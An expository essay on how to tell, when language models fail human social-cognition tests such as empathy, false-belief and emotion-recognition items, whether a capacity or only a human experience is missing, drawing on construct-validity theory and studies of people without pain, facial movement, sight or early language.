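# Separating missing capacities from missing human experiences in tests of AI social cognition

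## What social cognition tests measure and how their scores are interpreted

Social cognition is the set of abilities people use to understand one another. Four of them come up often in work on AI. Empathy covers working out what another person feels (cognitive empathy) and feeling something in response (affective empathy). Emotion recognition is naming an emotion from a face, a voice or a written description. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and knowledge to others. Moral reasoning is weighing what someone ought to do and why.

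Psychologists wrote social cognition tests for people, who have bodies, childhoods and feelings. Researchers now give the same tests to large language models, AI systems that produce text by predicting it one word or word fragment at a time. A model that does badly may lack the capacity being tested, or it may have the capacity but lack an experience the test assumes, such as a racing heart. The score alone doesn't show which. Psychologists had trouble interpreting scores on these tests long before anyone tested a machine.

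### What the items look like

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, an empathy questionnaire by the psychologist Mark Davis, has four scales of seven statements each, according to Eckerd College's web page on it. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, such as that they imagine a friend's point of view to understand the friend better. In an invented example of an emotion recognition item, the respondent sees a face with raised eyebrows and an open mouth and chooses between surprise, anger, disgust, and sadness. The classic theory of mind item is the false-belief task. For example, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, her brother moves them to a coat pocket, and the respondent has to predict where Anna will look first. The correct answer is the drawer, because she doesn't know the keys were moved. In a well-known moral reasoning dilemma, a man can save his dying wife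 only by stealing a drug. The respondent decides whether he should steal it and then rates how much various considerations matter.

Davis's statements are self-report items, in which the respondent describes itself and no answer is wrong. The face and the keys are performance items, for which the test's author has fixed the correct answer in advance. The drug dilemma falls between the two. Scorers don't mark "steal" or "don't steal" as correct, but they rank some reasons above others, following a theory of how moral thinking matures.

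Self-report is the most common format for measuring empathy, according to a review summarised in Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, but people are poor judges of their own empathy. Murphy and Lilienfeld (2019), in *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?*, pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and compared people's ratings of their own cognitive empathy with their results on tasks that required it. The ratings accounted for about 1% of the variance in task results, a correlation of around 0.1. Ratings of affective empathy predicted the same results about as well. *Self report and behavioral measures* reports similarly weak links between self-report and behavioural measures of self-control and emotional intelligence.

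Even in humans, a low score on "I feel" items is poor evidence that someone can't read other people. For a language model, these statements may also be false regardless of how well it reads people.

### Giving the tests to a language model

Researchers usually keep the items from human tests and reformat them as prompts, the text to which a model responds (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field). They normally add an instruction about the answer's format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used instructions such as "Respond only with a number" so that software could score more of the output. The model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the program running it either takes the most likely fragment or draws one at random. With random draws, the same model can give different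 answers to the same item, and a setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, ran each test in 15 separate chats per model. They presented the items one at a time in writing, scored the answers by the rules for human test-takers and compared them with answers from 250 people. They treated each chat as an independent observation because no chat carried over information from another. This checks how consistent one model's answers are, but it doesn't make 15 chats with GPT-4 equivalent to 15 of the human participants, who each had their own history.

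Other tests use looser formats, such as free conversation and simulations in which the model plays a character. Ye and colleagues consider these closer to real use but harder to standardise and score.

### Construct validity

Psychologists call an attribute that can't be observed directly, such as empathy, a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". This definition assumes that the test-takers are human. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct. It becomes the central question when, as with empathy, no outside criterion is good enough to check the test against.

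Cronbach and Meehl used an imaginary test, X, to show how the evidence builds up. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they are told they have failed a psychology exam, so X might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. If X measured ambition, it should have correlated with vocational aims, so that interpretation is ruled out. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of predicted relations around a construct a nomological network (from the Greek for "law"), and on their view a construct gets its meaning from its place in the network.

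They also cited an early failure in the measurement of empathy. Many studies of the time defined empathy as a judge's ability to predict how a person they had briefly observed would answer a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge tended to see people in general. A judge who assumes that everyone is fairly ordinary will predict ordinary people's answers well, even without picking up any cues from them.

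Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) describes two threats present in every test. Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct, as an empathy test made up entirely of photographs would. Construct-irrelevant variance means that the scores also reflect something else, which can raise or lower them. For example, a history exam written in dense prose underestimates how much history poor readers know, while a reading test overestimates the ability of pupils who already know the passage.

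A language model's test score can be too high or too low. If the items were in its training text, the model may reproduce memorized answers and score too high. Irrelevant formatting can also change the result. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes a study of moral dilemmas in which relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences, so those preferences can't have been purely moral.

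Cronbach and Meehl described a rough way to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. Squaring the correlation between two measures gives the share of variance they have in common. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, which the definition of creativity excludes. Then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires creativity, 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share. That share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%, and only more studies can narrow the range.

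People often disagree about what counts as irrelevant. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be excluded from a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teaching standards describe. Tests of empathy raise the same problem with bodily feeling. An item that presupposes a body is unfairly hard for a respondent without one if empathy means working out what others feel, but it measures part of the construct if empathy includes the feeling itself. Statistics cannot settle this disagreement because it is about what "empathy" means.

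Messick also insisted that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test, and that this meaning depends partly on who is responding. Good results with people therefore don't show that a questionnaire is valid for a machine. Researchers have to check whether the test relates to its construct in the same way for people and machines (measurement invariance).

AI benchmarks are checked inconsistently. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule. Of the definitions the benchmarks gave for what they measured, 47.8% were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Benchmark scores may also fail to distinguish one capability from another. Desai and colleagues ran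 56 benchmarks on 53 models and found that rankings on benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as rankings on benchmarks for the same capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

### Which account of validity suits a language model?

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid, and the disagreement matters more when the respondent is a machine. Freiesleben (2026) compared three accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

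Under the psychometrician Denny Borsboom's causal account, a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. Freiesleben finds this too demanding for language models, since it is unclear what having theory of mind would mean for a model beyond behaving as if it had it. Research that traces the computations inside models might one day identify such causes, but he thinks it has mostly explained narrow abilities, such as addition.

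On the inferential account, which Messick proposed and Michael Kane refined, validity depends on whether evidence justifies the conclusions people draw from a score. This avoids metaphysical questions, but Freiesleben objects that it does little to clarify what a contested construct like reasoning or morality is. He points out that Kane himself falls back on nomological networks for such constructs.

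Freiesleben therefore prefers Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account and turns it into a procedure. Researchers first write down a network that specifies which narrow tasks make up the capability and how it should relate to other capabilities. They then build and check a benchmark for each task, compute scores for many models, and test whether the correlations match the predictions. In his example, reasoning should rise with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. If the correlations don't match, researchers revise the benchmarks or the network. This procedure is easier with language models than with people, because giving the same model another dozen tests takes little effort.

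Borsboom objects that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it will produce correlations, so a good fit is at least necessary. If the fit is poor, either the measure or the theory may be at fault, though he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

Freiesleben's reply seems right as far as it goes. He would start from the human network because people will hear a word like "reasoning" in its human sense anyway, and he accepts that the network for models may end up different. But psychologists worked out the human network by testing people, nearly all of whom have bodies and grew up among other people, so it doesn't show which links depend on those conditions. If a model's scores on emotion tasks don't fit the network's predictions, the model may lack the construct, or it may lack the experience behind one of the links. Scores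 that do fit can also mislead. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard statistical models of benchmark scores tend to extract "capabilities" that are largely stand-ins for model size, a variable with no counterpart in human testing.

Lin's view is closer to Borsboom's. A model may agree with a statement about worrying over the future, but human anxiety presupposes experience of time, a lasting self and a body that can be harmed, and researchers have not established that current models have any of these. This is a strong objection to taking self-report items at face value. It is weaker against performance items, because a researcher can test whether correct answers hold up in new situations without first deciding what the model feels.

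### Performance and competence

Even a well-validated test only records what a respondent did on one occasion. Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish performance from competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt the terms to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Success doesn't prove competence, since a student may have cheated, and failure doesn't prove a lack of it, since a student who knows the material may panic. Millière and Rathkopf object that language model researchers apply this lesson almost entirely to successes and tend to take failures at face value.

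Failures need the same care, as research in developmental psychology shows. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands, as Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. When researchers showed infants an object floating in mid-air, the infants stared at it for longer than at a supported one, as if surprised. They had some grasp of falling, but an auxiliary demand (a demand of the task unrelated to that knowledge) had hidden it.

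The same kind of adjustment can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees' vocal tracts aren't suited to speaking English, so researchers raised one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he failed even without having to speak, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

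### An item that a model could fail for either reason

In an invented empathy item, Rosa is reading aloud a letter from her late father. Halfway down the page her throat goes tight and she stops, then tells everyone that she needs a glass of water. The respondent has to choose whether she most likely feels thirst, grief, boredom or irritation. The keyed answer is grief, so a model that picks thirst scores zero.

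The model may be unable to infer feelings from situations, which would be a gap in cognitive empathy. In that case, it should also tend to fail on a version of the story that leaves out the throat and the water and instead has Rosa fold up the letter and ask her sister to finish it. Or the model may understand situations well enough but mistake a tight throat for a dry one because it has never had a throat, much as a person who had never held back tears might. It should then get the version with the sister right.

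## Three ways a capacity can depend on an experience

A capacity is missing when a system can't do what the construct requires even under suitable conditions, such as clear instructions and a familiar format. An experience is missing when the respondent has never undergone what a test item refers to or presupposes. No language model has had a throat, so in Rosa's case the experience is missing even if the model answers correctly. The missing experience alone doesn't explain a wrong answer, because the explanation depends on which of three ways the experience relates to the capacity.

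The experience can be part of the capacity. A respondent that feels nothing doesn't have affective empathy, for example, however good its answers are.

The experience can be the usual way of acquiring the capacity. Most people learn how grief works by grieving or by living with people who grieve, but someone could learn the same things another way. The workshop report *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) makes a similar distinction about having a body. It says that it is difficult to deny that having a body helps learning, especially early in life, but reports disagreement about when a body matters to thinking after that.

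Or an item may just happen to mention the experience. Suppose Anna leaves the dentist with a numb mouth and chin, eats some soup and spills a little on her chin. The respondent is asked what Anna thinks is on her chin. She thinks nothing is there, because she can't feel the soup. The reasoning about belief is the same as in the story of the moved keys, but a respondent that doesn't know what an anaesthetic does will get the answer wrong.

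How to interpret the same failure depends on which of these relations holds. If the test is partly measuring whether the model shares the tightness in Rosa's throat, a model that answers "thirst" lacks the capacity because it has no throat. If having a throat is only the usual way to learn what a tight throat means, the failure doesn't settle the question, since the model may or may not have learned this from text. If it hasn't, the deficit is real and the missing experience explains how it arose. If the throat is an incidental detail of the test item, the failure is weak evidence about the capacity and the item needs replacing.

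### A doctor, a counsellor and a colour scientist

A doctor has never had a migraine, but she recognises the shimmering zigzags, one-sided throbbing and nausea, prescribes the right drug and knows which headaches need a brain scan. An examiner shows her three descriptions of how a phone screen looks during an attack and asks which one is real, and she picks a made-up one. If the exam measures diagnosis and treatment, the screen is an incidental detail and her mistake doesn't show that she is worse at either. But the experience is part of the capacity if the exam measures knowing what a migraine is like, and in that case she lacks the capacity.

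A counsellor who has never been bereaved is a harder case. A widow tells him that she laughed at a joke at her husband's funeral, and he concludes that she can't have loved him much. Most bereaved people would know better, since losing someone is the usual way to learn that grief comes and goes. He could have learned it from clients, colleagues or memoirs, but he didn't. His inexperience explains why he lacks the capacity, but he is still a worse counsellor for lacking it.

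The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. Jackson argued that she learns something new when she leaves and sees red for the first time, so the physical facts must leave something out. Philosophers still dispute that conclusion, but it doesn't affect how Mary would do on tests. She would get full marks in an exam on the science of colour, but if she were shown two unlabelled patches on her first day out and asked to point to the red one, she might have to guess. That would count against her in a test of recognising colours by sight, but not in a test of colour science.

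In all these cases the verdict depends on what the test is supposed to measure, so its designers have to decide this before they look at the scores. They may still disagree about what the capacity requires. For example, someone may insist that nobody can understand grief without having grieved.

Cappelen and Dever (2025) offer a way to check such claims in *Going Whole Hog*, which defends the view that language models have minds. They examine arguments that a model can't have some feature because it lacks something the feature requires. Their reply "Not Needed" accepts the lack but denies the requirement, while "Needed, But Present" holds that the model has the required thing in an unfamiliar form. Text, for example, might serve it as a kind of perception. To support "Not Needed", they look for a person who has the feature without the supposed requirement. If another counsellor who has never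 been bereaved understands the widow well, then understanding her doesn't require bereavement.

This check works well for any single experience but is less convincing when a respondent lacks nearly all of them. The second counsellor may never have lost a spouse, but he has missed people and buried a dog, and he may understand widows by drawing on those experiences. A language model has had no such experiences. The fact that people can manage without any one of them therefore doesn't show that a system can manage without all of them.

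### From a failed item to a missing capacity

People who infer a missing capacity from a low score usually leave part of the argument unstated. In full, it looks like this:

1. The respondent failed the item.
2. The conditions were suitable: the respondent understood the instructions, and the format didn't get in the way.
3. Apart from the capacity, the item requires nothing that the respondent lacks.
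4. A respondent with the capacity and everything else the item requires would normally pass.
5. So the respondent probably lacks the capacity.

Premise 3 is false when an item is experience-dependent and the respondent lacks the experience, as in the story about the dentist. It can still be true if the experience is part of the capacity, because the respondent then lacks nothing *apart from* the capacity. It can also be true if the experience is only the usual way of learning what the item requires. The item then requires the knowledge, however acquired, and a respondent without it lacks the capacity itself.

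When premise 3 is false, a failure is weaker evidence that the capacity is missing, but it is still some evidence. Suppose that 10% of people who have the capacity fail a four-option item, while those who lack it guess and fail 75% of the time. If the probability that the capacity is missing was 50% beforehand, a failure raises it to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.10), or 88%. Suppose also that 60% of respondents who have the capacity but not the experience fail the item. For a respondent without the experience, a failure raises the probability only to 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 56%.

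Cappelen and Dever use the term "Performance–Existence Fallacy" for treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks cognitive capacities. They imagine aliens with perfect recall who decide that humans have no minds because humans can't remember everything that happened 742 days ago. The aliens are clearly wrong, but "fallacy" is too strong a word for the general case. When premise 3 holds, failure is good evidence that the respondent lacks a particular capacity, even if it isn't evidence that the respondent has no mind. Cappelen and Dever themselves say that some failures can't be dismissed.

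### From a passed item to a capacity

The argument from success also depends on the weak premise that a respondent without the capacity would have failed. Rosa's story mentions a letter and a late father, and a model could answer "grief" just because that word often appears near those. Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, raise the same worry about patients with brain damage who seem to know what colour things are. "Grass" and "green" are so closely associated that a patient can give the right answer without access to knowledge of colour. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, cite the case of BERT, an early language model that did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. Its score fell to chance when researchers added altered items so that telltale words no longer favoured either answer.

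A capacity exercised by an unusual method can still be real, though. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to his trainer's reactions. Cappelen and Dever compare him with an imaginary Clever Mathematician, who proves theorems by watching his colleagues' eyes light up as he writes on the blackboard. Unlike Hans, who couldn't carry a digit or show that the order of addition doesn't matter, the mathematician can prove small results and use them to prove bigger ones. Cappelen and Dever conclude that at some point he is simply a mathematician. By that standard, a model that learned about grief from text has the capacity if it still answers correctly when the letter, the father and the stock phrases are gone.

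Passing doesn't show that the respondent has had the experience. The doctor has detailed knowledge of migraines but has never had one, so the knowledge doesn't require the feeling. Cappelen and Dever defend a style of argument that depends on such a requirement. If there is strong evidence that Smith shot Jones, and the killer must have owned a gun, then there is reason to think that Smith owned a gun. The same reasoning can't show that a model with detailed knowledge of migraines has felt one, because someone can have that knowledge without the feeling.

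### Do a model's words refer to anything?

A more radical explanation of the wrong answer about Rosa is that no word, including "throat", means anything to the model. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a system's symbols could have meanings of their own that aren't "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). He called this the symbol grounding problem and illustrated it with a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown characters.

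*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Mollo and Millière, 2023) explains that Harnad was writing about AI that manipulates symbols by explicit rules, and that he thought the symbol grounding problem could be solved. His solution, according to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), was to tie a basic set of symbols to perception and build the rest by combining them. In his example, someone who already knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from a description. So even Harnad didn't require direct experience of everything a word stands for.

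Bender and Koller applied the problem to systems trained only to predict text. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker might intend to communicate with it. They argue that such a system can't learn which expressions go with which intentions, because it receives only the expressions. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps the undersea cable between two stranded English speakers and learns to predict their messages. It then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other castaway is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "sticks" with anything in the world.

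The opposing argument draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed it for human speakers. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) illustrates it with Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. He refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano, even though he has never met Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may get its words in the same way.

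Cappelen and Dever (2021) had already defended an externalist view of AI in *Making AI Intelligible*. A banknote's value comes from how people use it, so nobody can explain that value by studying the note's fibres. They argue that what an AI system's output is about likewise depends more on the system's history and surroundings than on its internal calculations. They add that existing externalist theories rely too much on human peculiarities. A person's visual experience may represent a snake partly because their ancestors had to avoid snakes, but a program has no ancestors. Cappelen and Dever want to remove such details while still specifying which links to the world matter, since a theory that required only "some kind of relation" would be empty. In their later book, they point out that people can talk about Plato without having met him. Similarly, training text connects a model to things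 that the text's writers encountered.

Critics object that a speaker must intend to use a name as others use it, and a language model may have no intentions. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two replies. One is that a model's design already ensures that it continues past usage, as intentions do for people. The other is that mechanical repetition is enough to pass a reference on. Mandelkern and Linzen leave the question open. In their 2025 book, Cappelen and Dever no longer base their argument on a theory of reference. They treat ChatGPT's ability to tell people that Paris is the capital of France as an observed fact, which they expect theories to accommodate. Bender and Koller would still disagree, because they think the human reader supplies the meaning.

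If the externalists are right, someone can refer to a thing while being wrong about it, as Luke does with Peano. So if a model's word "grief" refers to grief, its wrong answer about Rosa is a mistake about grief, not a meaningless string. But reference doesn't give the model acquaintance with grief (philosophers' term for first-hand contact) or guarantee that it knows anything about grief.

If Bender and Koller are right, high scores don't show that a model trained only on text understands grief. They also expected the lack of meaning to show up in behaviour. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Millière and Buckner say current models can converse fluently on virtually any topic, so the behavioural prediction now looks wrong, though the claim about meaning could still be true.

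### Necessary or only helpful

An experience can also help with a capacity without being necessary for it. In research on embodiment, the study of how thinking depends on the body, Ostarek and Bottini distinguish three roles that simulation could play. Simulation is the reuse of sensory and motor processes when someone thinks about, say, kicking. It could be necessary, in which case nobody could think about kicking without it. It could contribute without being necessary, so that people who rely on it do measurably worse when something disrupts it, while others manage without it. Or it could be a by-product that makes no difference.

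Their review largely rules out strict necessity. People born without hands, for instance, can understand and remember hand actions as well as other people do. There is also good evidence that vision contributes to sighted people's thinking about visible things. In one experiment, 205 people judged whether words named something animate while doing a visual task with nonsense shapes. The visual task interfered more with judgments about things that people know more through sight.

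These results suggest that losing a helpful experience should slow a respondent down or cause a few extra errors, so such a loss is a poor explanation for a model scoring no better than chance. The interference experiments also show only how sighted people do the task. A system that learned the task without vision may not use anything that the shapes could disrupt.

### An excuse that fits every failure

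A language model has had no human experiences, so any failure on a test can be blamed on an experience it lacks. Someone could say that it failed the false-belief task because it has never mislaid its keys, or that it struggled with the drug dilemma because it has never been poor or married. An explanation that fits every failure can't be tested, and a developer could use it to dismiss any bad score.

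Embodiment research has the same problem. After reading that a ranger saw an eagle in the sky, people respond faster to a picture of an eagle with its wings spread than to one with its wings folded. Many researchers took this as evidence that readers picture the scene, but a purely abstract idea of a flying eagle would have the same effect. Ostarek and Bottini call it the "consistency fallacy" when researchers count a result as support for a theory without checking whether it rules out the alternatives. Contrary evidence isn't decisive either. If people born without hands understand hand actions, a defender of the theory can say that these people simulate the actions visually.

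*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (Dutriaux and Bottini, 2025) is a recent example of this flexibility. In the study, 25 people who were blind from birth or early childhood and 25 sighted people memorised phrases such as "to see a guitar", with their hands either resting on the table or held behind their backs. Because blind people explore objects by touch, the researchers predicted that holding their hands back would worsen their memory for the "seeing" phrases, but their memory improved. Dutriaux and Bottini still interpret the result as evidence that knowledge is grounded in bodily experience, since posture had no reliable effect on sighted people's memory for these phrases. They may be right, but a theory that can explain an effect in either direction is hard to refute.

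Ostarek and Bottini's solution is to test concepts of things that people can experience through only one sense, such as colour. If experience matters anywhere, it should matter there. In one study, people blind from birth didn't seem to know what colours animals usually are. Yet some blind people judge the similarity of colours much as sighted people do, so the broad claim that nobody can have colour concepts without seeing colour looks false. The narrower claim that people who can't see miss particular facts that sighted people's talk doesn't reliably convey fits these findings better.

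Excuses for AI systems should meet the same standard. Anyone who blames a missing experience has to name it and mark the items that depend on it before seeing the results. They should expect the model to fail those items and pass others that require the same capacity without the experience. Suppose a model gets 45% of stories with bodily cues right, but 90% of matched stories without them, such as the one in which Rosa hands the letter to her sister. If people find the two sets equally hard, the excuse is plausible. If the model gets 45% on both sets, its lack of bodily experience doesn't explain the failures.

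"It has no body" is too vague to predict where a model will fail, because people have written a great deal about tight throats, migraines and funerals. If the example of animal colours is a guide, a model should fail mostly on things that people who have had the experience rarely write down.

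## What can be known without the experience: evidence from people and from language models

Some people have never had a nearly universal experience, such as feeling pain, moving their face or seeing colour. Studies of these people are natural experiments, because if the experience is necessary for a capacity, none of them should have that capacity. However, the samples are small, and the condition that prevented the experience often causes other problems.

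### People who can't feel pain

In people with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, nerve fibres don't carry pain signals normally. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested whether such people can judge how much pain others are in. According to the blogger Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, the 12 patients didn't grimace at or pull away from prolonged pinpricks, strong pressure, or temperatures of 0 and 50 degrees Celsius.

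In one task, the patients rated from 1 to 10 how much a described event would hurt, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings of other people's pain didn't differ from a control group's. They were also about as ready as the controls to see pain in facial expressions. But they gave lower ratings than the controls to injuries in video clips of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a bar, in which viewers could neither see nor hear the injured person react. The patients also varied more among themselves and found the clips less upsetting.

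A likely explanation is that people talk about dentists and mosquito bites, and anyone can learn to read a grimace. A silent clip of an unfamiliar fall offers neither words nor a grimace, so the viewer has to work out how much the fall would hurt. Most people can draw on their own falls for this. The result fits the idea that a missing experience causes errors mainly where other people's words and reactions don't provide the missing information.

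Patients who scored higher on a questionnaire about sharing other people's emotions also tended to see more pain in both the faces and the clips, whereas the controls showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues concluded that enough empathy can make up for never having felt pain. But with 12 patients, any estimate of the link between empathy and perceived pain is imprecise. On a test of affective empathy, the patients' weaker emotional reaction to the clips would itself lower their scores.

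*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and two colleagues. Thirteen patients who couldn't feel pain and 13 controls watched videos of injuries and of faces in pain. In both groups, the videos activated the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which also respond when people are in pain themselves. Many researchers had taken such activity as a sign that observers simulate the other person's pain with their own pain circuits. The patients had no pain of their own to simulate, so the activity may instead reflect how unpleasant or important the scene is. A later scanning study, quoted in *hard to ignore* (Cocks), supports this caution. Two people who couldn't feel pain showed normal activity in these regions when researchers applied pressure that would have hurt anyone else.

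The two groups may still have processed the videos differently. Stronger activity in the two regions was associated with stronger bodily arousal in the controls but not in the patients. The patients' empathy scores, but not the controls', correlated with activity in regions that people use to take someone else's perspective. Jarrett suggests that the patients may have drawn on other kinds of suffering, such as grief or rejection. They lacked physical pain but had still felt distress, so their success doesn't show that someone who had never suffered could do the same.

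One's own pain system may also help in responding to other people's pain without being necessary for it. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* reports that when hypnosis dulls people's own pain, their brains respond less to the pain of others. People who have never felt pain may have developed another way of responding to it.

### People who can't move their faces

Moebius syndrome is a rare condition, present from birth, that paralyses most or all of the face. It provides a test of the motor simulation theory, which holds that people can recognise facial expressions quickly and accurately only by unconsciously imitating them. If the theory is right, everyone who has never been able to make the expressions should recognise them less efficiently than other people do.

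Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, compared 11 people with Moebius syndrome with 25 highly educated young adults. Supporters of the theory had complained that earlier tests were too easy to reveal subtle problems, so the researchers chose five demanding tasks:

- naming the emotion on a face shown for 150 milliseconds
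- naming the emotion on a face shown for one second
- naming emotions in video clips, some of which showed the expression at only 40% of full strength
- choosing a word such as "skeptical" or "suspicious" for a photograph of someone's eyes
- telling spontaneous smiles from forced ones

A score counted as typical only if it was higher than 0.85 standard deviations below the controls' average. Two of the 11 had typical scores on all five tasks, including one with some of the most severe paralysis in the group. When these two tried to imitate six basic expressions, they made much the same tiny movements for each one. The controls watched videos of the attempts and couldn't tell which emotion was which.

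The pair's mistakes also resembled the controls'. For the three tasks that used the six basic emotions, the researchers recorded how often each group gave each wrong answer to each expression. The two sets of errors correlated at more than 0.63 in every task. If the pair had been using an unusual strategy, they would probably have confused different emotions than the controls did.

Two exceptions are enough to refute a claim of necessity, even if the Moebius group's average score is lower. These two people count as exceptions because they couldn't produce distinguishable expressions but did well on five different tasks. The result applies only to moving one's face. All 11 participants could convey emotion in their speech, so the study doesn't show that someone without emotions could recognise them in others.

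The other nine scored below the cutoff on at least one task, but this is weak evidence for the theory. About 80% of a typical population would score above the cutoff on any one task. If scores on the five tasks were unrelated, only about a third would score above it on all five, though the true share is probably higher because the tasks overlap. Seven of the nine also did as badly or worse at recognising individual faces or hearing emotion in speech, neither of which should depend on imitating expressions. Moebius syndrome often affects vision, and participants who did worse on the first three tasks also tended to do worse on a test of visual perception.

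Earlier studies had found deficits. Vannuscorps and colleagues discuss one by Bate and colleagues (2013), in which five of six people with the syndrome had trouble with at least one of three expression tasks. Those five also had trouble recognising faces or objects, or with basic vision, while the sixth did well on all the tests. However, Rives Bogart and Matsumoto found no overall difference in how well 37 people with the syndrome and 37 controls matched photographs to emotion words.

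Facial paralysis may affect children more than adults. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation during emotion processing* (De Stefani and colleagues, 2019) reported that these children were worse at recognizing expressions and had weaker bodily responses to emotional scenes. Moving the face may help children learn to recognize expressions, and some children who can't move theirs may catch up in another way. Comparing children in one study with adults in another can't show this, because the groups may differ in vision and in many other ways. Researchers would have to follow the same children as they grow up.

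Facial movement may also help people who have it. Mouth guards and Botox injections in the forehead can change how well people do on some of these tasks. Vannuscorps and colleagues accept that the motor and visual systems influence each other, but they point out that one system can influence another without being necessary for it to work. For example, seeing a speaker's lips affects what people hear, but hearing speech doesn't require sight.

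### What blind people know about colour and seeing

Language can teach people a good deal about sight. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked sighted people and people born blind to judge how similar verbs were in meaning. Both groups made much the same fine distinctions among ways of looking, such as glancing and staring, and among ways of giving off light, such as flashing and glowing.

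In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), blind and sighted people ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people find colour the easiest of these features to put into words. This counts against the idea that blind people learn appearances mainly by remembering descriptions. They seem to infer many of them instead. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers and roughly what shape it is, but not whether it is brown or white.

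Blind people can understand how colour works even when they don't know the colours of particular objects. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind participants were less likely than sighted participants to name yellow as the colour of a banana or red as the colour of a stop sign. Yet both groups inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. They also gave similar explanations and extended the same reasoning to invented objects. A test that asked only for the colours of familiar things would miss this understanding.

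### Deaf children and false beliefs

Missing an experience can also leave someone without a capacity, and the best evidence comes from deaf children who grow up with little access to language. Most deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom don't sign fluently, so the children may miss years of everyday conversation. In *Deafness, conversation and theory of mind*, Peterson and Siegal (1995) gave a false-belief task to 26 deaf children aged 8 to 13. Only about a third passed, though hearing children usually pass such tasks at around age four or five.

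Schick and colleagues (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested whether deaf children do poorly on false-belief tests only because they misunderstand the wording of the questions. They gave 176 deaf children between about four and eight years old both the standard stories and tasks that needed very little language, such as choosing a surprised or unsurprised face to complete a picture story. Deaf children with hearing parents were delayed on both kinds of task, whether they used American Sign Language or spoken English. Deaf children with deaf parents, who usually sign from birth, did as well as hearing children of the same age. So neither deafness itself nor the wording of the questions explains the delay.

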